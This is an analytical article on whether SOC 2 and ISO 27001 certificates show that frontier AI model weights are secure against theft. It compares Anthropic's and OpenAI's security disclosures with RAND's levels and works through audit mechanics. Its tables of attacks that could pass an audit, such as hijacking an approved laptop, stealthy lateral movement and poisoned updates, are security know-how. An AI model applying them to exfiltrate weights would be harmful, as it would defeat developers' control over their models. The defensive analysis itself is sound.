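# Security certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 as evidence that AI model weights are protected

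## What is being claimed, and what a certificate is

SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 are two widely used security audits. For SOC 2, an accounting firm examines the safeguards of a company that runs a service for other organisations. For ISO/IEC 27001, a certification body examines how an organisation manages the security of its information. Software companies, including AI developers, show the results to customers who want some assurance before they hand over their data. Some AI developers also cite the audits as part of their explanation of how they protect the weights of their most capable models from theft. The thief in that case may be a foreign intelligence service, a threat that customers buying payroll software don't usually consider.

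### Weights, and why a theft is final

A large AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs the model on an enormous amount of data, and software adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. Anyone who has the finished weights, suitable chips and knowledge of the model's architecture (how the weights fit together) can run the model.

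Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model cheaply without paying to train it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose framework for protecting weights is now widely used, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. Not knowing the model's architecture is a weak obstacle, since RAND thought a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, points out that for many AI companies the trained model is the whole product. A competitor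 with a copy could serve it at almost no extra cost.

Weight theft threatens a developer's control over its model as well as its revenue. While the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines. Developers train many refusals into the weights themselves, but a thief could remove those and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale, according to *AI Security Priorities*. In a policy framework proposed in June, Anthropic (2026) lists the unauthorised exfiltration of a model's weights (copying them out) as a critical safety incident in its own right.

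The developer also cannot undo the theft. A bank can cancel a stolen card and an administrator can reset a stolen password, because these work only while someone else accepts them, but a thief can use stolen weights without anyone's cooperation. The original weights stay in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly. The press reports behind that count concern a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

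The weights of a leading model are expensive to produce but take up only a few terabytes, which fit on a handful of portable drives. Copying three terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take less than seven hours. RAND saw the size as some help to defenders, because a transfer that large is easier to spot and block than the transfer of a short design document.

A rival state that obtained those files could erase what *AI Security Priorities* describes as potentially years of technological advantage, and states have the means to try. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and that the director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Developers have recognized the threat. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) covers reports that OpenAI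 was recruiting from the CIA, and quotes the head of the intelligence company Strider as saying that foreign services target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

Weight theft differs from distillation, in which a company sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND includes distillation in its catalogue of attacks because an imitation can capture some of the original model's value. But distillation produces a different model, and the attacker does it using a customer's access, so protecting the weight files does not prevent it.

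### The claim

Developers and their critics tend to argue over claims of the form "the weights are protected against attackers of class X". RAND's five security levels are claims of this form, ordered by how capable the attacker is. Level 3 describes a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 describes one that can withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

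On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. This means their safeguards may work against criminals but could fall short against skilled, government-backed hackers, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The objection is fair, and an audit has an advantage here because the auditor does get access to internal systems.

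Testing a statement of this form requires separating it into an asset, an attacker and a degree of protection.

Protecting a model's weights means protecting every copy of them. RAND lists five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the developer's own internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. The public service alone can spread copies across rented chips and shared data centres in several places, and *CloakLM* notes that the same files stay there unchanged through millions of requests. RAND's catalogue of 38 attack routes includes forgotten, less secure copies. Good evidence that the main store is secure therefore doesn't show that the other copies are protected.

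The claim that "the weights are protected" has no settled meaning unless it specifies the attacker, because some attacker could always get them. The 38 routes in the catalogue range from guessing passwords to bribery, planting job candidates and armed break-ins, and different attackers can manage different ones. Eight are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but open to states. A developer can be open about which attackers it excludes. According to Faisal, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 put sophisticated insiders and state attackers using chains of new "zero-day" flaws (flaws still unknown to the software's maker) "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

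The degree of protection depends on words such as "likely". Under RAND's definitions, a system can *likely* thwart a class of attacker, and RAND's experts scored each attack route by the chance that a single operation would succeed. The chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 5% chance per attempt, twenty attempts give the attacker about a 64% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. This matters most for a determined adversary who keeps trying the same target instead of moving on after one failure.

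Evidence that a developer's model weights are protected has to address the right asset, the right attacker and the degree of protection together. A thorough audit of the developer's customer database covers the wrong asset. An afternoon's attack by a junior tester, whatever the result, tests security against the wrong attacker. A finding that the developer has "strong security" doesn't specify the degree of protection.

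### Attestation and certification

SOC 2 is an attestation, in which an accountant signs an opinion on a description that the audited company has written. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In the fuller version, Type 2, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the description is fair, whether the controls (the safeguards the company says it operates) suit their purpose, and whether they worked throughout a stated period. The company partly sets the standard it is judged by. According to *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the controls must give reasonable assurance that the company met its own service commitments and system requirements under the applicable criteria. In the SOC 2 report on OneTrust, a compliance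 software company, OneTrust selected the criteria, stated the controls and identified the risks, and the auditor gave an opinion on the outcome.

ISO/IEC 27001 is a published standard for information security management systems, and an organisation can have its system certified against it. Such a system is the set of rules, roles and routines the organisation uses to find the risks to its information, decide what to do about them and check that it has done so. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system "meets specific requirements". ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so a company is wrong to describe itself as "certified by ISO". People commonly call SOC 2 reports certificates too, which is harmless where the difference between the two does not matter.

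In both schemes, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, even though the auditor is responsible to readers who are not its client. Financial auditing has long had the same problem. The reliability of the audit therefore depends heavily on who oversees the auditor.

For SOC 2 in the United States, state boards license the accountants, and firms review one another's work under programmes run by the profession. For ISO/IEC 27001, a national accreditation body usually oversees certifiers, as UKAS does in the United Kingdom through its *Certification Body accreditation* scheme. It checks that they follow international rules, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets for management systems in general and ISO (2020) supplements for information security. Accreditation matters partly because it separates consultancy from certification. GRC Solutions' *Why use an accredited certification body?*, a page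 from a vendor with an interest in the matter, says that no accredited certifier will sell a client both. Accreditation is optional, however. ISO advises checking for it but cautions that a certifier without it may still be reputable.

The reader of a certificate sees much less than the auditor did. A Type 2 SOC 2 report contains the system description, management's written assertion, the auditor's opinion, and a list of the tests with their results. But the AICPA's rules restrict it to the company and to others who know enough about the system to interpret it, such as customers, business partners and some regulators. An outsider who reads on a developer's website that it "has SOC 2" learns only that a report exists. *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* compares SOC 2 with SOC for Cybersecurity, a separate report that suits general readers and normally covers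 a whole organisation's cybersecurity programme. For ISO/IEC 27001, anyone can confirm that an accredited certificate is valid by looking it up in CertSearch, a public database, as ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* explains. The auditor's detailed findings normally stay with the company.

### From the certificate to the claim

A certificate is a reason to believe something about the weights only as part of an assurance argument, which consists of a claim, evidence, and the reasoning that links them. People who cite certificates usually supply the evidence and leave the reader to work out the reasoning.

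Suppose a developer claims that its weights are protected against organised criminals, and offers a clean Type 2 SOC 2 report for the past year as evidence. The report supports the claim if roughly four things are true. First, the audited system includes every place where the weights are. Second, the controls that the auditor tested would, if they work as described, close the routes that organised criminals use. Third, the auditor actually did the tests. Fourth, nothing important has changed since the audited period ended. These are all factual statements, and a customer with the full report could check whether the system description covers the weights. The second is harder to establish, because the auditor's opinion concerns the company's commitments and the AICPA's criteria, and neither has to mention a class of attacker.

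Process evidence supports the claim that people followed a procedure, while outcome evidence supports the claim that an attack would fail. For example, a developer might require two managers to approve each grant of access to the weights. An auditor checks a sample of last year's grants, finds two approvals on every one, and records that the control worked. This is valid process evidence, but it doesn't show whether the developer would stop an attacker who bypasses the approval process by exploiting a flaw in the storage software or taking over the laptop of someone with approved access. To find that out, the developer would have to hire skilled people to attempt such attacks and report how far they got.

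RAND warned that organisations may follow an overly flexible framework and still be insecure, while an overly prescriptive one may lead them to focus on the list instead of their own needs. It offered its own lists of measures as information for security teams and expressly declined to call them a complete standard or a compliance regime.

Outcome evidence also has limits. A failed attack shows only that a particular team did not succeed with the budget and weeks it had, and a state may have methods that team has never heard of. The absence of any known theft of the weights is weaker evidence than it sounds. RAND found that most advanced attackers stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

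Process evidence also has the advantage of covering a longer period. A penetration test may last a few weeks, whereas a Type 2 report often covers most of a year, and much of what keeps ordinary attackers out is routine work done every week, such as installing updates, removing old accounts and checking who has access. RAND's level 2 consists mainly of these fundamentals, applied everywhere. A determined adversary will also use an unpatched server if one is available. So a certificate could be useful evidence that the easy ways in are closed, even when the attacker is a state, provided that the audit covered the systems that matter for protecting the weights.

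How strongly a certificate supports the claim that model weights are protected depends on the particular audit, weights and attacker. Judging each case requires asking what would have to be true for the certificate to support the claim.

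## How Anthropic and OpenAI cite certifications for weight security

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangers they expect from their models and how they will respond. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model-evaluation organisation METR, found that every policy commits the developer to securing the weights of its more worrying models against theft by increasingly sophisticated adversaries. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite SOC 2 and ISO 27001 when they explain how they protect their weights. How much support the certificates give depends on where they appear in the explanation and what else the company offers.

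### Anthropic's ASL-3 report

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the third level, ASL-3. Anthropic first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, and had not determined that the model needed it. The security half of ASL-3 requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This requirement does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or insiders who work for a state or can access the systems that process the weights.

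Anthropic wrote this standard and judges its own compliance. The criteria cover threat modelling, security frameworks, audits and the premises of outside partners. The security frameworks criterion calls for aligning with published advice where appropriate, under the heading "existing guidance". The examples include RAND's report on weights, SOC 2, ISO 42001 (a standard for managing AI systems) and NIST 800-53 (the US government's catalogue of security controls), but not ISO 27001.

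Under "existing guidance", Anthropic reports that it has achieved SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and CSA STAR Level 2, a cloud-security scheme that builds on SOC 2 or ISO 27001. Under "audits", it adds that each of the four required an audit. "Compliance attestations and certifications" is one of 28 entries in the table that matches Anthropic's security measures to the criteria.

The audit criterion requires more than certificates. Anthropic expected its audit plans to include independent validation of its threat model, sampling to check that the controls operate, and regular attacks by expert red-teamers, people hired to break in as a real adversary would. A SOC 2 Type 2 report could supply the sampling if the auditor sampled the controls that protect the weights. Someone other than the SOC 2 auditor has to validate the threat model and carry out the attacks.

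The lower standard, ASL-2, also mentions SOC 2 compliance as an example of external validation. Its aim is only a system that can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers. Under Anthropic's scheme, developers at both ASL-2 and ASL-3 would hold a SOC 2 report, so the report cannot show which level a developer has reached.

Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy versions that on 14 May 2025 it widened the group of insiders ASL-3 does not claim to protect against. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic was now claiming protection against fewer people, but its certificates could stay the same because neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 requires the company to name an attacker.

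### The controls and tests behind the claim

Most of the support for Anthropic's claim comes from purpose-built safeguards. Anthropic added more than 100 new controls for ASL-3, including two-party control over access to the weights. An employee must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, so an attacker who takes over one employee's account still needs that approval. The permission expires automatically.

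Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the limit were, for example, ten megabits per second, copying three terabytes would take about four weeks instead of a few hours, giving defenders much longer to notice. In May 2025 Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected to lower them until even an attacker who had compromised much of its systems would find it very hard to remove the weights undetected. It also thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

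The company also allows only approved software to run on employees' devices, requires extra review and cryptographic signatures for changes to sensitive code, and sets traps for intruders. Security and related roles made up 5.2% of its staff, near the low end of the 5–10% expected under the standard.

These descriptions of defences are weak evidence that the defences work, but Anthropic also reports some tests. It ran red-team exercises to simulate attacks and find oversights, and it hires penetration testers and pays outsiders who report flaws. Earlier, third parties audited the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and made "important suggestions" for improving it.

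That design audit is better evidence about weight security than any of the four certificates. The auditors examined controls meant to protect the weights, presumably against the relevant attackers, and they found faults, which suggests that they looked hard. But Anthropic does not name the auditors or publish their findings, and a design audit cannot show that people follow the design. The red-team exercises are also hard for outsiders to assess, because Anthropic does not say how long the attackers had, what access they started with or how far they got.

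A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a period that has already ended, so the one Anthropic held in May 2025 could contain little about controls the company had only just introduced. Later reports could cover those controls if Anthropic and its auditor put them in scope.

### Anthropic's change from lists to arguments

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the lists of controls required at each safety level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls those lists "overly rigid". Anthropic (2026) gave broader reasons when it announced the new policy. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. As an example of such safeguards, it cited RAND's level 5, which RAND had described as "currently not possible".

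The body of the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001. The policy instead recommends that any developer whose model reaches a given threshold make "a strong argument" that neither using the model nor stealing its weights will make a catastrophe significantly more likely. If a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic thinks this argument would likely require security roughly at RAND's level 4. Anthropic does not commit to following this industry-wide recommendation alone, but it does promise protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

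This is an improvement in one respect, because an argument, unlike a list of controls, has to connect the safeguards to a harm and to the people who might cause it. An argument is also harder to check, though. An outsider can ask whether a company has two-party control and get a yes or no, but two competent people may disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests that standards bodies or auditors might review such arguments until governments do.

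The evidence now appears in the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, which must describe its safeguards and discuss how effective they are. In the February report, Anthropic wrote that it had "attempted to broadly align" its security programme with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, while extending them to cover risks specific to model weights. This wording is weaker than in 2025, when the company wrote of certifications it had achieved, but it does not mean that any certificate has lapsed. Anthropic treats the standards as a base that it has to build on, which is a fair account of their value.

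The same report describes ten controls on the weights. Some were new to readers of the 2025 report, such as a rule that staff with high cloud privileges must prove their identity again every hour. Another control rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so that stolen credentials should be useless on the attacker's own machines. Anthropic explains the purpose of each control but gives no test results.

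The second report came out in August 2026 and is 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it on ai.rud.is, points out that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six. The redactions are reasonable, since the caveats could show an attacker where to start. They also leave the public in much the same position as someone who knows that a SOC 2 report exists but isn't allowed to read it.

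Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent, according to ai.rud.is. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and better models are helping attackers faster than defences are maturing. As Anthropic blocks other ways of obtaining a model's abilities, such as distillation, stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive. The first two trends are a particular problem for certificates because they describe systems as they were last year.

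Unlike a public certificate, the Risk Reports include evidence of things that went wrong. In April 2026, after a tip from outside, Anthropic confirmed that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to its models. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that no one took any weights and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The incident is mildly reassuring about the security of the weights but less so about detection, because the route had been open for several weeks before Anthropic heard about it.

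The Anthropic policy also adds outside review, which is compulsory when a heavily redacted report covers models that can automate AI research. The company is already running pilots. Reviewers would see almost all of the report and publish their criticisms. They may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. These conditions are strict compared with those of an ordinary audit, where the client pays. But Anthropic requires expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities rather than in computer security, although it may divide the report among specialists. Reviewers judge the report's information and reasoning, and the policy does not require them to inspect or attack the company's systems. A third party will also check each year that Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but that check expressly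 excludes substantive outcomes. The new arrangements therefore do not replace an auditor who goes into the company and samples its access records.

### OpenAI's three documents

OpenAI cites the certificates in three documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards the company expects to need as its models become more dangerous. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), dated the same day in April, answers the OECD's voluntary questionnaire. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. When OpenAI (2026) published that document, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

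| Document | Standards it names | How OpenAI refers to them | Other checks on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | ISO 27001, SOC 2, NIST SP 800-53, FedRAMP | Its practices "align with" them | Third-party audits, adversarial testing, rewards for reported flaws |
| OpenAI's answers to the OECD, April 2025 | The same four, plus ISO 27701; ISO 42001 "under review for future alignment" | Its practices are "aligned with" them | An independent audit at least once a year, red-teaming with outside partners |
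| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701; SOC 2 Type II | Its programme is "aligned with" the ISO standards and "supported by" SOC 2; it also lists ISO 27001 certification | Red-teaming, penetration testing, vulnerability scanning |

A company can describe itself as "aligned with" ISO 27001 or FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for authorising cloud services, without outside confirmation. In the two documents from April 2025, OpenAI claims only alignment, though one of its answers to the OECD mentions gathering evidence for ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which suggests that audits were under way. The 2026 document makes the stronger claim that SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification have validated the company's controls. Two of the other ISO standards it names, 27018 and 27701, concern personal data and have little to do with weights.

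The OECD's form includes a question about how a company limits access to its model weights. OpenAI begins its answer with the four standards and then discusses the weights separately. It says it grants access only to people whose roles require it, keeps the weights in secured infrastructure and has a dedicated team for insider threats. It also cites its six published measures for securing advanced AI infrastructure, which are meant to complement traditional cybersecurity. One of the six is AI-specific audit and compliance programmes, so OpenAI seems to think that existing audits leave something out.

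OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that, for models at its High level of capability, the company will have third-party auditors check its security regularly to ensure "compliance with relevant standards and robustness against identified threats". A clean SOC 2 report is process evidence, so it would satisfy the compliance requirement but leave open whether the security is robust against those threats, which takes outcome evidence to show.

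OpenAI does not explain how an auditor should test robustness, or against which attackers. The security appendix mentions external and internal adversaries without grading them by skill or budget. For misuse by customers, the same appendix lists the claims OpenAI would want to make, the safeguards that could support each claim, and possible ways to measure whether the safeguards work. One of these measures is red-teamers' "success per resources", meaning what they achieved relative to their effort. For theft of the weights, the appendix lists required practices but no such measure. Success per resources would suit weight theft very well, because it relates a test's result to the resources available to an attacker. OpenAI had not yet specified any security standard for the framework's higher capability level, Critical, and committed to halting further development of a model at that level until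 it had.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists model weights, training data and customer data among the assets that its security programme protects. The protections are encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by several people, detailed logs and physical security at the data centres. Under a separate heading, "security assurance", the framework lists red-teaming, penetration tests, SOC 2 audits and ISO 27001 certification as ways of validating security controls in general. It does not specify which of these checks covered the controls on the weights. It also does not identify which attackers OpenAI claims to protect the weights from, so Anthropic's claim is more testable on this point.

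### How far a certificate should move an estimate

An example with invented numbers shows how much evidence a certificate provides. Of 1,000 AI developers, 200 can resist a certain class of attacker, and 99% of those 200 hold the certificate. So do 90% of the other 800, because the audit mostly tests other things.

| | Hold the certificate | Lack it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can resist the attackers | 198 | 2 | 200 |
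| Cannot resist them | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Total | 918 | 82 | 1,000 |

An outsider who doesn't know whether a developer holds the certificate should give it a 20% chance of being able to resist. Learning that the developer holds the certificate barely raises that chance, to about 22%, because 198 of the 918 certificate holders can resist. Learning that it lacks the certificate cuts the chance sharply, to about 2%, because only 2 of the 82 developers without one can resist.

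What drives the result is the ratio between the two rates of holding the certificate. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio, and here it is 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds:

(0.20 ÷ 0.80) × 1.1 = 0.275, which is a probability of about 22%.

Adding more certificates of the same kind helps little. If a developer had four certificates, each with a ratio of 1.1 and independent of the others, the chance would rise to about 27%. The true figure would be lower because real certificates are not independent, since several audits can rely on the same policies and records.

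The certificate is stronger evidence of protection against weaker attackers, because an auditor has a fair chance of catching the lapses in routine upkeep that let them in. If only 30% of the developers unable to keep out opportunists held the certificate, with the other numbers unchanged, holding it would raise the chance that a developer can keep them out from 20% to about 45%. A well-designed attack exercise could provide similarly strong evidence of protection against strong attackers. If 70% of the developers able to resist them passed the exercise, and 20% of those unable to resist passed by luck or because the testers were not good enough, a pass would raise the chance that a developer can resist from 20% to about 47%.

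The real rates are unknown, and there are too few leading developers to estimate them from. The 90% is the figure most open to dispute. Someone who thinks SOC 2 is strong evidence of resistance to a given attacker has to believe that many developers who would fail against that attacker also fail to get a clean report. That is plausible for criminals who use well-known methods, but hard to believe for a state agency that knows of flaws no one else has discovered. The 2% also deserves some caution, since a young company may lack a certificate only because it has not yet applied. The two main certificates don't distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI, because both companies cite both.

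### Certificates as one layer

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presents a certificate as sufficient proof that its weights are safe. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was not claiming total assurance, and it devoted most of its security chapter to other measures. OpenAI lists its audits alongside red-teaming and penetration tests. This suggests that the certificates are one part of a larger case, and it is fair to judge them by what they add to the rest.

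Certifications can add evidence that the other layers lack. The outside audit of Anthropic's controls covered their design, and a red-team exercise shows how the defences held up on the days of the attack. Neither establishes that staff followed the two-party rule day to day, but an independent accountant can establish this by sampling a year of access requests. ISO 27001 also commits Anthropic to repeating its risk assessments as threats change, which keeps the rest of the case up to date if the company does this well.

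Anthropic's 2025 report and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework do not state whether the audits covered the systems that hold the weights. Either company could disclose this in a sentence at little risk, since the answer would not help an attacker. Until they do, outsiders can confirm that the certificates exist but not that they cover those systems. The evidence that does concern the weights, such as the design audit and the red-team results, remains private.

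## What a SOC 2 report tests

A company that commissions a SOC 2 audit chooses which system the accountant examines. An AI developer could get a clean report on a system that includes every copy of its weights, or on one that leaves out all the machines it trains models on.

### From the company's promises to the auditor's opinion

AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) sets out the criteria for judging the safeguards. The AICPA revised its explanatory notes in 2022 but did not change the criteria, as the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) notes. arc42's *SOC 2*, a reference page on software quality, still lists the 2017 criteria as current.

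Management first describes the system's infrastructure, software, people, data, procedures and boundaries, and what the company has promised customers. It then chooses which of the AICPA's five categories of criteria the report will cover. Security is compulsory in practice, because the 33 "common criteria" that make up the security category also apply to every other category. The other four categories are optional, and most of them add further criteria.

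Of the 33 common criteria, 17 come from COSO, a general framework for internal control in companies. They cover topics such as ethics, board independence and how the company assesses risk. The other 16 are the most relevant to weight theft, and cover access, system operations, changes to systems, and risks from disruption and suppliers.

Management also lists the controls that it thinks satisfy each criterion, and the auditor works from that list. In ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), a complete report on a British hosting company, the auditor, A-LIGN, notes that it examined only the criteria and controls management had specified.

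Many of the criteria end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". The AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 audit, these objectives are the company's own commitments and system requirements. For example, the auditor judges restrictions on physical access to data centres only by whether they are good enough to meet those commitments and requirements.

Companies mostly promise to keep their customers' data safe. The security commitments ANS lists are to limit users to the information their role requires and to encrypt customer data. If an AI developer has made similar promises and told customers nothing about its weights, the auditor has little reason to test the controls on the weights.

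The SOC 2 criteria can cover model weights. The AICPA defines security to include preventing or detecting the theft of information, and its definition of confidential information extends to trade secrets and intellectual property, including material meant only for a company's own staff. An audit would bear on weight theft if the developer itself chose to designate its weights as confidential, put the systems holding them inside the system description, and include the confidentiality category.

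### Type 1, Type 2 and SOC 3

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. The auditor judges whether the controls would work if people operated them properly, but does not test whether people do. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a Type 1 report. METR has about 30 staff and holds sensitive information about unreleased AI models. Its auditor, Insight Assurance, found the controls on its evaluation platform suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. This is a reasonable start for a young organisation, but it provides little evidence that the controls work in practice.

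A Type 2 report also covers how the controls worked over a period, which for ANS was the year to 31 July 2025. For each control, it gives the test and the result, which is usually "No exceptions noted". An exception is a case where the control did not work as management described.

One of ANS's controls required staff to acknowledge the employee handbook and code of conduct every year. A-LIGN sampled 25 current employees, and none had done so. ANS blamed gaps caused by sickness and maternity leave, which seems unlikely to explain all 25 cases. A-LIGN still gave a clean opinion, concluding that the controls had operated effectively "in all material respects".

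That opinion is defensible, because an annual signature on a handbook does little for security and A-LIGN found no exceptions when it checked that new employees had signed. But an auditor can evidently give a clean opinion even when a listed control fails completely, so a reader needs the test results to see which controls failed and how much they matter. If the failed control were two-person approval for access to the weights, an outsider who knew only that the report was clean would not know about the failure.

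A SOC 3 report is a public version of a SOC 2 report. It contains an opinion on whether the controls worked but leaves out the detailed tests and results. Readers of a SOC 3 report on ANS could therefore have seen the clean opinion without learning that 25 signatures were missing.

### What the auditor inspects

A-LIGN tested ANS's controls in four ways. It asked staff questions (inquiry), watched them apply a control (observation), examined documents and system settings (inspection), and repeated some of the company's own procedures (re-performance), but none of these methods involves trying to break in.

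Four groups of criteria are most relevant to weight theft. For each group, the table gives examples of evidence an auditor can inspect and of attacks that could succeed even if all that evidence is in order.

| Area | What the company has to do | Evidence an auditor can inspect | An attack that could still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical access | Give access only to authorised people and remove it when they no longer need it | Access policies, approvals, quarterly reviews, checklists for leavers | Taking over the laptop of someone with approved access |
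| Monitoring | Watch for anomalies, investigate them and respond | Settings of the detection software, logs, incident records | Moving through the network without triggering an alert |
| Change management | Authorise, test and approve changes to systems | Change tickets, review settings, patching schedules | Hiding malicious code in an update that reviewers approve |
| Supplier risk | Assess and manage the risks that suppliers bring | Contracts, questionnaires, suppliers' own audit reports | Breaking into a supplier whose paperwork is in order |

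The access criterion most relevant to weight theft is CC6.7, under which a company restricts the "transmission, movement, and removal of information" to authorised users. METR lists three controls for it: encrypting portable devices, managing mobile devices centrally and encrypting sensitive data sent over public networks. These protect against lost laptops and eavesdroppers, but none of them would limit how much data an intruder inside the network could send out, which is what Anthropic's bandwidth limits are meant to do.

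METR's auditor was right to accept the three controls, since METR does not guard terabytes of its own weights and CC6.7 lets management choose the controls. But one company can satisfy CC6.7 with a policy of encrypting laptops and another with a hard cap on outgoing traffic. Both can truthfully advertise a SOC 2 report, though only the cap limits how quickly a thief could copy model weights out over the network.

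For monitoring, METR lists intrusion detection, log management and alerts when measurements cross set thresholds. An auditor can confirm that the software is running, that someone receives the alerts and that staff recorded and resolved past incidents. Finding out whether the software detects a careful intruder would take a simulated intrusion. The criteria don't set a minimum chance of detection or a maximum time to detect an intrusion.

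Change management matters because an attacker may find it easier to alter the software around the weights than to steal a password. ANS requires management to approve changes before staff make them, and a colleague to review code before it goes live. A-LIGN checked both by inspecting a sample of change tickets. To check that ANS installs security updates on a schedule, A-LIGN looked at the patching settings and one patching job. These checks are useful evidence that ANS has a working routine, but they do not cover changes an attacker makes without a ticket. A-LIGN also did not judge whether the reviewers would have spotted sabotage.

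The audit is least direct on supplier risk, where it checks that ANS read what its suppliers sent rather than testing the suppliers' security. ANS's management reads its suppliers' audit reports and questionnaires, and A-LIGN inspected the questionnaires for a sample of suppliers to confirm that management had done so.

### Whether penetration testing is compulsory

The AICPA does not require a penetration test. It mentions such tests in a "point of focus", or explanatory note, attached to criterion CC4.1, under which a company evaluates whether its controls are present and working. The note, as quoted by the compliance software company Drata, lists penetration testing as one option alongside internal audits, vulnerability scans and several other kinds of assessment. The AICPA states that using the criteria does not require anyone to assess whether a company has addressed each point of focus.

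In practice, many auditors expect a penetration test. *Do I Need a Penetration Test for SOC Compliance?* (2026), from the accounting firm Moss Adams, says a test is not explicitly required but is strongly recommended. *Are Pen Test and Vulnerability Scans Required for a SOC 2 Report*, from the audit firm risk3sixty, warns that some firms may refuse to issue a report to a company that won't commission a test, and says risk3sixty is itself reluctant to issue one in that case. A reader who knows only that a company has a SOC 2 report can guess that the company has probably had a penetration test, but cannot be sure.

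METR's report shows that a company can promise its customers a test that the audit does not cover. METR's security commitments include penetration tests of its production environment. Under CC4.1, it lists self-assessments, risk assessments, supplier reviews and continuous vulnerability scans, but no penetration test appears there or among its other controls. METR may well carry out the tests, but its auditor had no such control to examine.

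If a company lists penetration testing as a control, the SOC 2 auditor can inspect the tester's report and check that the company fixed the faults. The evidence of whether the defences work then comes from the tester. In its *Security Measures*, part of its customer terms, OpenAI commits to having "the Services" tested at least once a year and to supplying a summary on request. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2024) lists one such summary for OpenAI, with reporting dates of 11 to 15 December 2023. If those dates cover the whole test, it lasted five working days. A week is a normal length for a commercial test and would find plenty of ordinary mistakes, but a state agency that wanted the weights could spend years trying to steal them.

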